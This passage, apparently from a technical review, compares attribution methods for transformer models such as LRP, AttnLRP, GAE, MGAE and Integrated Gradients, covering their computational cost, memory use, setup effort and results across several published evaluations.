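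Song and colleagues found that their mask beats a random one and that restoring the other heads makes the ranking worse. Both results are averages, so a discarded head could still decide some predictions. A better test would be to switch off the discarded heads in the classifier itself and check whether its predictions stay the same, but the paper has no such experiment. Voita and colleagues' pruning experiment, in which the heads with recognisable functions survived longest, gives some indirect support to the premise that some heads are unimportant. But they kept training the model as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could have taken over the work of the others.

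Song and colleagues acknowledge they don't know where the irrelevant information comes from or what it contains. They also expect larger language models to learn relations between words that fall outside the paper's four categories.

*LRP4RAG* (2024) uses LRP to detect false statements by language models that answer from retrieved documents. It does not select heads, on the grounds that they are hard to interpret and their importance is hard to compare across layers. Instead, it filters the relevance after the backward pass. The paper presents this as a design choice, not as a test of head masking.

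### One mask for every text

MGAE computes its mask from a whole dataset, so the mask may be wrong for a particular text. A positional head that attends to the previous token 85% of the time does something else in the other 15%, and that could be what matters for a particular review. A head that follows direct-object relations has none to follow in "not a bad film". Because the mask depends on the dataset, explaining a single prediction first requires a suitable collection of texts.

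The paper reports no test of whether a mask fits individual texts, and no comparison with masks computed separately for each text. Anyone using MGAE to look for a model's mistakes could therefore miss some. For example, if a classifier has learnt to react to an irrelevant name through a head with no recognised function, MGAE could hide that mistake.

### Where the discarded relevance goes

The normalisation is meant to restore conservation. In its corrected form, it restores the total by giving the relevance of discarded heads to the retained ones. In the example, masking head 3 redistributes its relevance of 0.2, so head 1 gains 0.15 and head 2 gains 0.05, although neither contributed any more to the prediction than before. If no head in a block qualifies, the formula divides zero by zero.

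The paper doesn't compare MGAE with and without the normalisation, so the normalisation's effect on the token scores is unknown. Even with exact conservation, the final scores wouldn't be shares of the logit, because MGAE combines the blocks by rollout, as GAE does.

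## What each explanation costs to compute

Gradient×Input, CP-LRP, AttnLRP and GAE each need one forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier. Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out need many passes for a single text. But the number of passes doesn't reliably predict running time, because the same method can take twice as long in one implementation as in another. It also doesn't account for memory use or setup work, which differ more between LRP, GAE and MGAE than the number of passes does.

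### Counting passes

In a linear layer, the forward pass multiplies the input by a weight matrix. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the transpose of that matrix, which takes the same amount of computation. Training needs another multiplication to compute the weight gradients, but an explainer can switch that off. For a text of 512 tokens, BERT-base (the smaller version of BERT) takes about 48 billion multiply-adds for the forward pass and about 53 billion for the backward pass.

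CP-LRP takes slightly less compute than Gradient×Input. Because it treats the attention weights as constants, its backward pass skips the query and key matrices, which hold a sixth of each layer's weights.

Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step on the path, so 50 steps take 50 times as much computation as Gradient×Input. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full text and one for each token, or five passes for "not a bad film". A text that fills all 512 positions has 510 ordinary tokens and needs 511 passes, about 240 times the arithmetic of Gradient×Input. But the same passes give the effect of each token on every class, whereas the gradient methods need a new backward pass for each logit.

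MGAE multiplies gradients by LRP relevance, so it needs a forward pass, a gradient pass and a relevance pass. It also requires head selection, which takes one forward pass for each text in the dataset, plus the parser's analysis. Users run the selection only once per model and dataset, because MGAE uses the same mask for every text in a dataset.

### From passes to seconds

Arras and colleagues measured how much the implementation affects AttnLRP's speed by running it in two ways on the same sentences. The first used LXT, a toolbox by AttnLRP's developers, which at the time replaced the backward function of every layer with explicit relevance rules. The second used the altered gradient, which changes only the non-linear layers and leaves the rest to automatic differentiation. The altered gradient was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

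These are medians over 1,000 sentences on two types of Nvidia GPU, the V100 and the A100. Arras and colleagues give only the ratios, not the times or memory use. The sentences were short, averaging 30 tokens for BERT and 11 for Llama across the whole dataset. On such short inputs, a GPU spends much of its time starting operations, so the advantage may be smaller for long reviews.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also uses the altered gradient for efficiency. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many predictions of a forecasting model, so it needs many explanations.

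The only recent side-by-side timings of LRP, GAE and MGAE come from Mihaila, who reports how many texts per second each explainer handled with BERT-base. The table converts some of the results to seconds.

| Method | Texts per second | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 19.23 | 0.05 |
| Attention rollout | 15.38 | 0.07 |
| AttCAT | 7.19 | 0.14 |
| LRP | 2.87 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.84 | 0.35 |
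| GAE | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| MGAE | 2.54 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 5.1 |

Mihaila ran all methods on the same hardware with the same batch size, but doesn't specify either, or give the text lengths or the number of steps for Integrated Gradients. The absolute times are therefore of little use for planning. Mihaila also wrongly describes the paper's own explainer as about 70 times as fast as LIME, a method that queries the model on thousands of altered texts. The published figures give a factor of 116 for LIME and about 70 for Integrated Gradients.

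The ratios are more informative, and some are odd. Raw attention needs only a forward pass, so a method with one additional backward pass should take two or three times as long. AttCAT, which also uses gradients, is in that range, but LRP and GAE take nearly seven times as long as raw attention. Grad-CAM is no faster than GAE, even though it needs the gradients of only one layer and GAE needs those of all twelve. The most likely explanation is that the slower methods all ran through shared code that calculates LRP relevance in every layer, whether or not the method uses it. If so, a separate implementation of GAE would be faster than the table shows and might come close to AttCAT's 0.14 seconds.

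MGAE takes 0.04 seconds longer per text than GAE. That is too little time to scan a dataset, so the figure presumably leaves out head selection. At the speed of raw attention, selecting heads on 10,000 texts would take about nine minutes, plus the time for parsing. This adds fairly little to the 66 minutes or so needed to explain all 10,000 texts, but it is much longer than the 0.4 seconds needed to explain a single review.

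Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out can save some time by running their passes in batches, because the passes don't depend on one another. A GPU can process 50 versions of a short text as one batch, often in much less than 50 times the time one version takes, but the batch needs correspondingly more memory.

### The memory GAE needs

GAE needs every attention map and its gradient. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and for 512 tokens each head has a map of 512 × 512 entries. At 4 bytes per entry, the maps take

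$$12\times12\times512^2\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx151\ \text{MB},$$

and their gradients take as much again. The total of 302 MB is less than the 440 MB that the model's own weights occupy, so it is no obstacle on an ordinary GPU.

The size of the maps grows with the square of the text length. BERT-base accepts at most 512 tokens, so the last two rows of the table are for a hypothetical model of the same shape that accepts longer texts.

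| Tokens | Attention maps | Maps and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 MB | 1 MB |
| 128 | 9.4 MB | 19 MB |
| 512 | 151 MB | 302 MB |
| 2,048 | 2.4 GB | 4.8 GB |
| 8,192 | 38.7 GB | 77.3 GB |

With ordinary attention code, Gradient×Input also has to keep the attention maps, because the library needs them to calculate the derivatives of the softmax and the values. GAE additionally keeps the gradients of the maps, which an ordinary backward pass discards as soon as it has used them.

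### One row instead of the whole matrix

GAE as published updates a matrix $R$ with one row and one column per token. Each update multiplies two 512 × 512 matrices, so the twelve layers take $12\times512^3\approx1.6$ billion multiply-adds. But a classifier needs only the [CLS] row of the result. Let $e$ be a row vector with a 1 at the [CLS] position and zeros elsewhere. The [CLS] row is then

$$e\,(I+\bar A_{12})(I+\bar A_{11})\cdots(I+\bar A_1),$$

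and we can work this out from the left, one vector at a time:

```
r = one_hot(CLS)
for A_bar in weighted_maps_from_last_layer_to_first:
    r = r + r @ A_bar
```

Each step now multiplies a vector by a matrix, so the twelve steps together take $12\times512^2\approx3$ million multiply-adds. The result is the same apart from rounding, because the weighted maps don't depend on $R$ and regrouping a matrix product doesn't change its value. In the earlier example with tokens a and b, the scores are again 0.75 and 0.26.

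The saving in time is small for BERT, since 1.6 billion multiply-adds are only about 3% of a forward pass. The saving matters for long texts, because the arithmetic in the full update grows with the cube of the text's length. At 8,192 tokens, the full update would take more than three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

The saving in memory is useful sooner. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, and updating $r$ requires the maps in the same order, so a program can update $r$ as soon as a layer's gradients arrive and then discard them. GAE then stores only one layer's gradients at a time, which takes 13 MB instead of 151 MB. This shortcut doesn't directly apply to GAE's cross-attention rules, because they normalise the matrices at intermediate steps.

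### Why fused attention kernels get in the way

Many current models calculate attention with a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, a single GPU program that performs all the steps of an attention head without storing the full attention map. It works through the tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals.

In the earlier attention head, the exponentials of the scores for "not", "a", "bad" and "film" were 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 2.72. A fused kernel might process the first two words and keep two totals, the sum of their exponentials (8.39) and the sum of their value vectors weighted by those exponentials. It then discards the two exponentials, adds the next two words to both totals, and divides the weighted sum of the values by the sum of all four exponentials, 18.5. The output is the same as before, but the kernel never stores the attention weight of 0.40 for "not".

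During the backward pass, the attention kernel recalculates the blocks and returns gradients for the queries, keys and values, which is all Gradient×Input needs from it. GAE also needs the attention maps and their gradients, which don't exist outside the kernel. Its users therefore have to switch the model to ordinary attention code, which is slower and uses quadratic memory. The same is true of MGAE, which also uses the maps to select heads. A custom kernel could weight and clip each block for GAE before discarding it, but it would have to be written first.

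CP-LRP and AttnLRP can keep the fused kernel. Holding the attention weights constant is the same as holding the queries and keys constant, and AttnLRP's halving works just as well outside the kernel as inside. With `half` as defined earlier for AttnLRP, the code becomes:

```
# CP-LRP
Y = fused_attention(detach(Q), detach(K), V)

# AttnLRP
Y = half(fused_attention(half(Q), half(K), V))
```

### The memory objection to backward passes

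A backward pass needs each layer's intermediate results, which a forward pass alone could discard once the next layer has used them. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes gradient-based explanations impractical for large models. According to the paper, backpropagation takes almost twice the memory of a forward pass, so an operator would have to leave half the GPU's memory unused in normal operation or run a separate copy of the model for explanations.

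AtMan, an alternative from Deiseroth and colleagues, needs no backward pass. It turns down the attention to one token at a time and records how much the model's loss changes, which takes one forward pass per token. In tests on one 80 GB A100, using texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, AtMan needed little more memory than a plain forward pass, while Transformer Attribution needed more than twice as much and ran out of memory on the larger models. In another test, AtMan took one to three seconds to explain the 144 tokens of an image, about ten times as long as Transformer Attribution. Deiseroth and colleagues say that AtMan's passes can run in parallel and that suppressing whole chunks of text at once can save more time.

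The comparison is from 2023 and doesn't include GAE, CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Transformer Attribution is also an unusually memory-intensive baseline, because it stores both relevances and gradients for every attention map.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report newer measurements for AttnLRP in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. They had Llama 3.1-8B summarise 70 news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens on an 80 GB A800, and explained the output as the model wrote it. AtMan ran afterwards, and its speed includes that time.

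| Method | Peak memory | Increase over no explanation | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16.1 GB | – | 7.46 |
| AtMan | 16.3 GB | 1% | 1.66 |
| AttnLRP | 24.1 GB | 50% | 3.49 |
| Attention rollout | 42.6 GB | 165% | 3.04 |

Lan and colleagues report smaller increases, 33% for AttnLRP and 62% for rollout, because they divide the extra memory by each method's own total. The averages for AtMan and rollout cover only the articles on which those methods finished. Lan and colleagues were also promoting a less computationally demanding method of their own, so they had no reason to favor AttnLRP.

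These results weaken the objection but don't remove it. AttnLRP increased memory use by half rather than doubling it, and it ran more than twice as fast as AtMan. Its time per token rose by a factor of 2.1, roughly as expected from adding a backward pass. Rollout needed the most memory, even though it uses no gradients. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so at 3,936 tokens and 2 bytes per entry, its attention maps alone take about 32 GB. GAE would need both these maps and their gradients, so for long texts the objection is stronger against GAE than against AttnLRP.

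A backward pass also doesn't have to keep every intermediate result in memory. According to LXT's documentation, AttnLRP's memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique, does this by storing the results of only some layers and recalculating the others when the backward pass reaches them, which takes roughly one more forward pass. With a checkpoint every three layers, BERT-base would hold the attention maps of three layers at a time, using 38 MB instead of 151 MB. The documentation also describes the computation as constant in the number of layers, but this can be true only of the number of passes, since each pass takes longer in a deeper model.

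The memory requirement hardly matters for a BERT-type classifier, because a few hundred megabytes fit on any recent GPU. Users can also run the explainer later on the texts they care about.

### The work of setting up

Gradient×Input needs almost no setup. A programmer runs the model on the summed embedding vectors, computes the gradient of the logit with respect to them, and multiplies the two. Integrated Gradients adds a loop and requires the user to choose a baseline and a number of steps. Arras and colleagues point out that users normally have no correct explanation to tune these choices against.

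LRP needs rules that fit the model. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) write that the main practical drawback of such methods is the effort of adapting them to each architecture. The altered gradient reduces this effort to a few lines of code for each non-linear operation, but the programmer still has to find all these operations in each new model.

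Arras and colleagues had the same problem with ALTI-Logit, a related method that divides the logit in a second, specially written forward pass. To extend it to the Llama models, they adapted it to a different normalisation and to a form of attention in which heads share keys and values. They didn't attempt BERT, which applies LayerNorm after the residual connection instead of before attention, because they would have had to redesign much of the algorithm.

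*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to the basic operations that the deep-learning library records, such as additions and multiplications, instead of to whole layers. Its program, DynamicLRP, runs the model, adds the information LRP needs to the recorded graph, and then follows the graph back from the output. The program normally waits until all the relevance from above has reached an operation before dividing it among that operation's inputs. If it has to postpone the division, it stores the necessary steps and completes them later. A new architecture built from operations that already have rules should need no new ones, although someone still has to choose a rule for each operation, and the dispute over the softmax remains.

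Setting up GAE on a standard BERT requires configuring the model to return its attention maps and telling the library to keep their gradients. Setup takes more work for models whose code doesn't expose the maps.

MGAE requires the most preparation. It needs LRP rules, access to the maps, a collection of suitable texts and a parser for their language. The user also has to repeat the head selection after fine-tuning the model again, since the heads may have changed.

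### The costs side by side

The memory column is for BERT-base and one text of 512 tokens. It counts only attention maps, plus their gradients and relevances if the method keeps them. The times in seconds come from Mihaila, who doesn't name the hardware or give the length of the texts. "LRP, explicit rules" is the version of LRP in Mihaila's comparison. A dash means that neither Mihaila nor Arras and colleagues timed the method.

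| Method | Passes per text | Memory for attention maps | Setup work | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 151 MB; none with a fused kernel | Almost none | – |
| CP-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 151 MB; none with a fused kernel | Change attention, LayerNorm and activation | – |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 151 MB; none with a fused kernel | As CP-LRP, plus halved gradients for products | 1.83–1.98 times as fast as LXT |
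| LRP, explicit rules | 1 forward, 1 relevance pass | At least 151 MB | A rule for every type of layer | 0.35 s |
| GAE | 1 forward, 1 backward | 302 MB; 164 MB if gradients are used layer by layer | Access to maps and their gradients | 0.35 s |
| MGAE | 1 forward, 1 gradient pass, 1 relevance pass | Up to 453 MB | LRP rules, access to maps, parser; once per model and dataset, 1 forward pass for each text | 0.39 s |
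| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | As Gradient×Input, for each step run in parallel | Baseline and number of steps | 5.1 s |
| Leave-one-out | 1 forward per token, plus 1 | 13 MB for each copy run in parallel | Choice of how to remove a token | – |

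## How the methods compare with gradient-based explainers

The papers that introduced CP-LRP, AttnLRP, GAE and MGAE mostly reported that their own method did best. Later comparisons are less consistent, and in some a plain gradient does as well as LRP. Arras and colleagues tested whether explainers can find the subject of a verb, and Mihaila compared highlighted words with human rationales. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) scored six explainers on five models. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) tested attention-based and gradient-based explainers by masking tokens.

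The table shows a selection of their results. "LRP" can refer to very different rules, so a dagger marks LRP results from papers that didn't specify rules for attention and LayerNorm, or that used rules older than CP-LRP. Higher scores are better, except for sufficiency.

| Study | Model and data | Measure | LRP family, GAE and MGAE | Gradient-based | Other | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
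| Arras and colleagues | BERT-base, verb agreement | Subject in top two tokens | AttnLRP 0.775, CP-LRP 0.688 | Gradient 0.775, Gradient×Input 0.292 | – | 0.080 |
| Arras and colleagues | GPT-2 small, verb agreement | Subject in top two tokens | AttnLRP 0.705, CP-LRP 0.738 | Gradient 0.592, Gradient×Input 0.262 | ALTI-Logit 0.867 | 0.277 |
| Arras and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | Subject in top two tokens | AttnLRP 0.884, CP-LRP 0.690 | Gradient 0.283, Gradient×Input 0.365 | ALTI-Logit 0.690 | 0.241 |
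| Mihaila | BERT-base, SST-2 | Token F1 | GAE 0.350, MGAE 0.350, LRP† 0.339 | Integrated Gradients 0.287, Grad-CAM 0.234 | LIME 0.347, ExpNet 0.398 | 0.258 |
| Mihaila | BERT-base, hate speech | Token F1 | GAE 0.391, MGAE 0.391, LRP† 0.372 | Integrated Gradients 0.345, Grad-CAM 0.396 | LIME 0.290, ExpNet 0.473 | 0.387 |
| Mersha and colleagues | BERT-base, IMDB | Agreement with experts | LRP† 0.274 | Gradient×Input 0.066, Grad-CAM 0.194 | LIME 0.698, SHAP 0.435 | – |
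| Mersha and colleagues | DeBERTa-xlarge, IMDB | Agreement with experts | LRP† 0.198 | Gradient×Input 0.313, Grad-CAM 0.650 | LIME 0.969, SHAP 0.663 | – |
| Eggen and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | Comprehensiveness | – | [CLS] attention × gradient 0.236, Grad-SAM 0.115 | SHAP 0.178 | 0.039 |
| Eggen and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | Sufficiency (lower is better) | – | [CLS] attention × gradient 0.208, Grad-SAM 0.229 | SHAP 0.179 | 0.302 |

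LIME and SHAP treat the classifier as a black box. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, and SHAP estimates each token's average effect over many partly masked copies. ExpNet is Mihaila's own method.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a test in which grammar determines the relevant word. In "the author of the books writes", for example, the verb is singular because "author" is singular, and "books" has no effect. They took 29,000 natural sentences, used a parser to find the subject of each verb, and had six language models choose between the verb's singular and plural forms. They kept only the sentences that the model got right and applied each explainer to the difference between the logits of the two forms.

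This setup differs from ordinary text classification in two ways. The models are plain language models with no classification layer, and one word determines the answer, whereas the evidence in a film review may be spread over several sentences. The group also isn't neutral, since Samek co-wrote the original LRP paper and both Samek and Lapuschkin helped develop AttnLRP. The paper uses "LRP" to mean CP-LRP with a rule for the activation function.

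On BERT-base, AttnLRP ranked the subject among its top two tokens in 77.5% of sentences, and so did the plain gradient, which scores a token by the size of its gradient vector. CP-LRP did so in 68.8%. The sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so chance can't explain that gap.

Two other measures rank AttnLRP and the gradient in opposite order. The gradient has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.718 against 0.705), which averages a score of 1 when the subject comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. AttnLRP has the higher relevance mass accuracy (0.260 against 0.245), which is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. Differences this small would hardly be visible in a heatmap. AttnLRP has a clearer lead on BERT-large, where it places the subject in the top two in 64.1% of sentences, against 55.5% for the gradient and 56.0% for CP-LRP.

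The ranking of the methods changes with the model family, so the best explainer for one family may not be the best for another. On GPT-2, CP-LRP beats AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit finds the subject more often than either. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP is far ahead with 88.4%, while the gradient, which did well on BERT-base, gets 28.3% and barely beats random scores. Within each family, the larger model shows much the same pattern as the smaller one. Arras and colleagues write that they can't yet explain the differences between families, since the models consist of similar parts.

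Gradient×Input does badly everywhere, and on GPT-2 small it finds the subject slightly less often than random scores do. This may be because it adds up hundreds of signed products per token, so large positive and negative products can cancel, whereas the size of the gradient vector has no signs to cancel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gradient×Input does a little better than the gradient on Llama.

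Raw scores also aren't comparable between model families. Random scores find the subject in 8% of sentences on BERT but in 24 to 28% on the other models. Arras and colleagues suspect this is because the tokenisers split text into different numbers of pieces. A more important reason is probably that BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama receive only the words before the verb, which leaves fewer tokens to choose from.

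The fourth measure, per-token accuracy, reverses the ranking. It counts a subject token as correct if its relevance is positive, and any other token as correct if its relevance is zero or negative. On BERT-base, Gradient×Input scores 0.497, AttnLRP 0.376 and the gradient 0.041. The gradient method uses the size of a vector, which can't be negative, so it marks every token as evidence. Its score is so low because only about 4% of tokens belong to the subject. Random signs score 0.500, better than every method on this model. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a false assumption, since a word that isn't the subject can still support the right verb form.

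That objection partly applies to the other measures too. In "these authors write", the word "these" also reveals the plural. If a model relies on it, a faithful explainer will highlight "these" and lose points. Annotation errors also affect the scores. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues always took the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the corrected data, a larger difference than many of the gaps between methods.

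### Agreement with human rationales

Mihaila fine-tuned BERT-base for three tasks and compared ExpNet with thirteen baselines, including one that marks words at random. The test sets contain 436 film reviews from SST-2, 752 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and 161 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a dataset for judging grammar. Like Arras and colleagues, Mihaila used only texts that the model classified correctly. The scores measure plausibility, so they can't show which words BERT used.

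On the film reviews, GAE has the highest token F1 of the established methods (0.350), but its lead over LIME (0.347) and LRP (0.339) is well within the margin of error. Integrated Gradients scores 0.287 ± 0.032, a 95% interval that includes the random baseline's 0.258. Annotators had marked 39 of every 100 words that GAE highlighted and 33 of every 100 that Integrated Gradients highlighted, compared with 26 of every 100 words chosen at random.

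On hate speech the margins of error are smaller, about ± 0.008, so GAE's lead of 0.046 over Integrated Gradients is clear. Grad-CAM, which did worse than random on the film reviews, is the best of the established methods here, with 0.396. LRP has slightly higher precision than GAE, 0.544 against 0.528, but a lower F1 because it highlights fewer words.

On hate speech, LRP and Integrated Gradients find more of the annotators' words than random marking would if it highlighted as many words as they do. The random baseline has a higher F1 here too, at 0.387 compared with 0.372 for LRP and 0.345 for Integrated Gradients, but it highlights about 39% of the words and LRP only about 20%. (The paper's main table gives 0.387 for CoLA and 0.293 for hate speech, but the precision and recall in its appendix show that the two are swapped.) If the random baseline highlighted 20% of the words, its F1 would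 be about 0.27. If it highlighted as many words as Integrated Gradients, its F1 would be about 0.31.

The number of highlighted words affects F1 more seriously. Highlighting every word gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of words that annotators marked. It would therefore have an F1 of about 0.41 on the film reviews and 0.56 on hate speech, higher than any method in the comparison, including ExpNet. Most of the established methods come close to this on CoLA. Mihaila had them highlight 15 tokens, which is more than many of the sentences contain, so GAE, MGAE and LRP all have a recall of 1.000, and their F1 scores of about 0.355 don't measure the quality of their rankings.

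ExpNet has the best F1 on all three tasks, but it has two advantages. First, it was trained on rationales, and the test scores explanations against rationales. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, so its training included no rationales for the test task, but it did learn what kinds of words annotators mark. (For the film reviews and CoLA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales, while people annotated the test texts.) Second, ExpNet sets the number of words it highlights. On the film reviews it highlights nearly three times as many as GAE, and its higher F1 comes entirely from recall, since its precision is 0.285 compared with GAE's 0.391.

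AUROC is a fairer basis for comparison because it uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off. ExpNet has the highest AUROC on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods score slightly higher on the other two tasks.

GAE and MGAE have identical F1, precision and recall to three decimal places on all three datasets. With thousands of highlighted words, two different rankings are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Either masking the heads changed almost none of the top words, or the code used the same scores for both methods. Either way, the results don't justify the extra preparation MGAE requires.

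It is also unclear which LRP rules produced these results. Mihaila cites the original 2015 paper for "LRP" and describes "FullLRP" as a version that stops at the last transformer block. The two labels may be swapped, since "full" suggests a complete calculation. FullLRP also scores only 0.218 on the film reviews, whereas stopping at the last block improved LRP in the tests by Chefer and colleagues and by Song and colleagues.

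### Six explainers on five encoder models

Mersha and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge, on IMDB reviews and on tweets. They compared LIME, SHAP, Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, raw attention and LRP with the ε-rule. They give no LRP rules for attention or LayerNorm, but their code must treat those layers specially, because LRP and Gradient×Input differ widely in their results. In a ReLU network, the ε-rule alone gives nearly the same scores as Gradient×Input.

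Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. The agreement score is a strict form of average precision that counts a word only when the explainer and the experts give it the same rank. If an explainer finds the experts' five words but swaps the last two, it scores 0.6, although ordinary average precision would be 1.

LIME scores highest on IMDB with every model, and its 0.969 on DeBERTa-xlarge would mean that it reproduced the experts' order almost perfectly. That score is surprisingly high, given that people often disagree about which words matter. But on tweets with BERT-base, LRP scores highest at 0.599, followed by SHAP at 0.573 and LIME at 0.469.

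On IMDB, LRP's agreement falls as the models get larger, from 0.643 on TinyBERT to 0.198 on DeBERTa-xlarge, while Gradient×Input's rises from 0.078 to 0.313 and overtakes it. Missing rules for attention could cause errors that build up over more layers, but the models also differ in design and training data. Without the exact rules, the decline is not evidence against CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

The other three measures are harder to interpret:

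- Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small change to the text, and lower is better. LRP is the least robust method, with 0.543 for BERT-base on IMDB, while raw attention gets 0.002. But the formula doesn't adjust for scale. In a review of 500 tokens the attention weights average 0.002, so they can't change by much, whereas multiplying all LRP scores by 100 would make LRP look 100 times less robust without changing a single rank.
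- Consistency compares two copies of a model trained from different random starting points. It is high if the explanations differ most on the texts where the attention weights differ most. Raw attention scores 0.9999 because the test compares it with itself.
- Contrastivity measures how much the explanations for two classes differ. LRP has the highest score on DeBERTa-xlarge, 0.937. An explainer that returned random numbers would also give different explanations for different classes, so a high score is good only if the differences are correct.

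Mersha and colleagues also average the four measures into one score, with robustness reversed, and LIME scores highest. Some of the combined scores don't match the values in their tables. For LRP on DeBERTa-xlarge and IMDB, the four values average 0.553, but the combined score is 0.681. Even a correct average would mix agreement with experts, dependence on scale and similarity to attention, none of which measures faithfulness.

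### Attention, gradients and SHAP

Eggen and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking tokens in BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics. They calculated comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and how often the top 20% of tokens alone led to the original prediction. Their comparison doesn't include LRP, GAE or Integrated Gradients, but one of their own methods is nearly the same as GAE.

They present it as a Shapley value. In this case, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of one number per token, so each token adds the same amount to every set it joins, and its Shapley value is simply its own number. Eggen and colleagues point this out themselves. The number is the attention from [CLS] to the token times its positive gradient, averaged over all heads and layers:

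$$s_i=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(\ell,h)}_{\text{CLS},i}\,\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{\text{CLS},i}}\right)^{\!+}.$$

Up to a constant factor, this is GAE without the terms that multiply several layers' maps together. Cui and Fan found these terms negligible in image models. If they are also negligible in BERT, the results indicate how well GAE would perform.

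On the full SST-2 test set, gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] has a comprehensiveness of 0.227, compared with 0.134 without the gradients. Grad-SAM, which also includes attention between ordinary tokens, gets 0.152. Both the gradient and the focus on [CLS] therefore help. SHAP gets 0.219, which is no real difference from 0.227 because each value has a margin of about 0.013. However, SHAP needs many forward passes, while the gradient-weighted score needs only one forward and one backward pass.

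On longer IMDB reviews, the gradient-weighted score does better than SHAP on comprehensiveness (0.236 against 0.178) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.208 against 0.179). The margins of error are only about 0.002, so both differences are real. The formula for comprehensiveness divides by five, but tokens are missing at only three levels (10%, 20% and 50%), so the gap of 0.058 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.10 in the model's output at those levels. SHAP's top 20% of tokens also preserve more of the predictions. On news topics, SHAP is ahead on all three measures, though by smaller amounts.

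### Newer variants on both sides

*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* (Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard, 2026) adapts AttnLRP to a transformer that processes DNA sequences. Explanations of convolutional networks can pick out relevant patterns in genome sequences, and the study examines whether explanations of transformers can too. Nobody can mark the important letters of a DNA sequence by reading it, as annotators do with the words of a film review, so evaluators have to judge an explanation's plausibility against known biological patterns.

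Switching between AttnLRP and CP-LRP doesn't always change the ranking much. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's constant-weight rule in a model of gene activity. The two gene rankings had a correlation of 0.999 or 0.946, depending on which cells supplied the relevance. However, the two methods differed greatly in the verb test on BERT-base and Llama, so a user who has both can check whether the choice matters for a particular model.

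Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG) is a gradient-based alternative. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, object that Integrated Gradients scores only the input and doesn't show how relevance develops between the layers. CA-LIG therefore applies Integrated Gradients to the vectors that enter each layer, combines the resulting scores with the gradients of the attention maps, and carries the relevance across the layers. Unlike GAE, CA-LIG produces signed scores, so it can show evidence against a class.

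Mersha and Kalita report that CA-LIG gave more faithful attributions than established methods on sentiment, long documents, hate speech and images. They invented the method, so their claim deserves the same caution as the first reports on AttnLRP or GAE.

Integrated Gradients attributions already depend on the choice of input baseline, and CA-LIG needs a baseline for every layer. A vector of zeros is even harder to interpret in layer 7 than at the input, because it has to represent a neutral state partway through the model's computation. The attributions in each layer add up to the difference between the real output and the output for that layer's baseline, so the total can change from layer to layer. The layer 7 vector at the position of "bad" also contains information from other words, which is the same problem that attention rollout tries to solve. Starting a separate path at each of BERT-base's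 12 layers takes roughly six and a half times as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same number of steps.

*LIG* (2026) has a similar name but a different aim. It applies Integrated Gradients separately to each attention block and each feed-forward block, from the vectors that enter the block to those that leave it. Completeness then holds at every block, much as conservation does in LRP, so the contributions within a layer can be chained. The method is therefore close to LRP, but it uses an averaged gradient instead of a propagation rule.

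### How two measures can reverse a ranking

SHAP and gradient-weighted attention give different results on IMDB, but this doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb and not bad" a 0.95 probability of being positive (the probabilities in this example are invented). Explainer A picks "superb" and "not" as the two most important words, and explainer B picks "not" and "bad".

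| | Explainer A: superb, not | Explainer B: not, bad |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the chosen words | 0.10 ("and bad") | 0.93 ("superb and") |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Probability with only the chosen words | 0.70 ("superb not") | 0.85 ("not bad") |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Token F1 for the human rationale "superb", "not", "bad" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

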